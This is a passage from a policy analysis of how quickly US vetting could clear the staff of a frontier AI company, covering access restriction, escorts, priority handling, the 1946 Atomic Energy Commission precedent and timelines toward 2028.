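The government could therefore vet a frontier developer's workforce without expanding its vetting system. Hiring more investigators nationally would do little to speed up the process for the company, because the delay comes from the sponsorship rules, how quickly the company submits applications, and the wait that every applicant faces.

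A count of cases leaves out two things that could slow the vetting. These cases would take more work than average because so many AI staff have foreign ties. They would also be concentrated around San Francisco, so investigators there could fall behind even if the national figures barely changed.

### Giving fewer people access

Reducing the number of people who need the deepest check saves the most time. Thiergart and colleagues propose a design that would help by keeping the weights in small, isolated parts of the network. Only systems that must handle the weights directly would run there, including those for training, answering requests and studying a model's internal workings.

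Nobody may write code interactively inside these areas. Researchers write experiments elsewhere, and the code enters only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed to prove that nobody has altered it. AI-generated experiments run in confined environments outside these areas. Many researchers could then work on a model without being able to copy it.

This arrangement would slow research, since a scientist could no longer open a model and try something on the spot. It would also take time to build. The draft concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and chips with the right security features. A company could draw up its list of 300 people in a week, but the systems that make the list accurate could take years.

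### Interim access with escorts

New staff can also begin work before the final decision. If a preliminary determination took 45 days, all 3,000 citizens in the example could start within 19 or 20 months instead of 26. Citizens with complicated foreign ties would probably have to wait for the final decision more often than most applicants.

A preliminary determination uses only partial data, and a candidate prepared by a foreign intelligence service could easily pass it. The company then relies on workplace controls, such as the escorts that Thiergart and colleagues require in the hardened areas.

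A company has the fewest vetted staff to serve as escorts early in the process, when the most people need escorting. Suppose one escort can watch two people. If the company has vetted 100 of its 300 engineers, those 100 must spend the whole day watching the other 200 instead of doing any engineering. When only 50 people are still waiting, 25 escorts are enough. The company should therefore vet its future escorts first, and can start with recruits who already hold clearances, since a government investigator has examined their histories.

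### Priority handling and early preparation

If DCSA gave AI staff the faster clearances that Nevo proposes, it might handle each of a company's cases within 75 days, its goal for all Top Secret clearances. The 180 citizens among the staff with access to the weights would then finish in about nine months instead of 15. All 3,000 eligible employees would still take 20 to 21 months, down from 26, because most of their delay comes from submitting their cases. Giving AI staff priority also delays other applicants, which is easier to justify for 180 people than for 3,000.

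Early preparation helps large groups more. During set-up, employees can collect their old addresses, travel dates and the names of foreign contacts, the parts of the government's form that take longest to reconstruct. If this allowed the company to submit 1,000 cases a month, the total for 3,000 people would fall from 26 months to 17. The company can offer help and checklists without collecting the answers, so preparation need not create another file for a foreign intelligence service to steal.

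Private vetting can run alongside the government process. A company could finish its own check on the 300 people with access to the weights before the government opened its first case. Some work would be duplicated, but that is a small problem compared with letting unvetted people have access to the weights for a year.

### How the Atomic Energy Commission cleared its workforce

The United States government has vetted an entire high-technology workforce before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission. Under the act, no one could have access to nuclear secrets until the FBI had investigated their character, associations and loyalty and the commission had decided that giving them access was safe.

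When the commission took over on 1 January 1947, it inherited roughly 38,000 contractor employees and 4,000 civilian government workers. The invented company, submitting 250 cases a month, would take about 14 years to submit 42,000.

Congress had foreseen the problem, and the Act let anyone the Army's wartime project had given access keep it until the new investigations were finished. The plants kept running while the FBI worked through the files. The workload remained heavy, and in 1952 Congress moved most of the investigations to the Civil Service Commission, leaving the FBI with the most sensitive positions.

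A law for AI companies could copy both steps. It could let existing staff keep their access during the checks, which would start with the people who can reach the weights. It could also assign routine cases and the hardest cases to different agencies.

The transition relied on the Army's wartime vetting, which had missed several Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, came with the British delegation, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance about him. George Koval, an American citizen born in Iowa, had spent most of the 1930s in the Soviet Union and trained with its military intelligence service before the US Army posted him to the uranium works at Oak Ridge. Both men had left those posts by 1947, but if they had stayed, the Act would have let them keep working until the FBI reached their cases.

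Unlike AI companies, the atomic plants belonged to the government, their secrets were classified by law, and many of their workers lived in closed towns. AI researchers can move to a nearby rival, and a large share of them are foreign citizens. The atomic precedent is good evidence that the government can investigate tens of thousands of industrial staff if Congress tells it to and accepts some risk in the meantime, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI company would keep its researchers throughout the process.

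### Against the AI timetable

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to building one as the main case for their highest level of security, since a thief could use such a model to build better ones. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. Companies have often missed or changed such targets, but a security plan should not depend on delays.

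If a company started vetting on 1 January 2027, full clearances for its 3,000 citizens would be complete around March 2029, a year after OpenAI's target date. Only about 250 of them would have a decision by the end of March 2028. With hiring, the queue would last until September 2030. If Anthropic kept adding people at its recent average rate, it would have about 9,000 staff by March 2028, so even the assumption of 5,000 would be far too low.

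Plans that cover fewer people fit the available time better. Private checks on the 300 people with access to the weights would finish in June 2027, and private checks on all 2,000 research staff would finish around the end of that year. Without priority handling, clearances for the 180 citizens among those 300 people would arrive just in time, in late March 2028.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate the highest security level within six months of deciding to do so. The 26-month plan would be complete by then. A company could not wait until it decided to activate before starting the plan, because a Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average. Even if it had already finished all its set-up and filed every form on the day it decided, it would typically receive its clearances two months after the six-month deadline.

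The staff would need clearances beforehand, but the NISPOM bans pools of cleared staff. Until Congress or the agencies create an exception, a company that wants to be able to activate the highest level in six months has to vet most of its people privately and keep those checks up to date.
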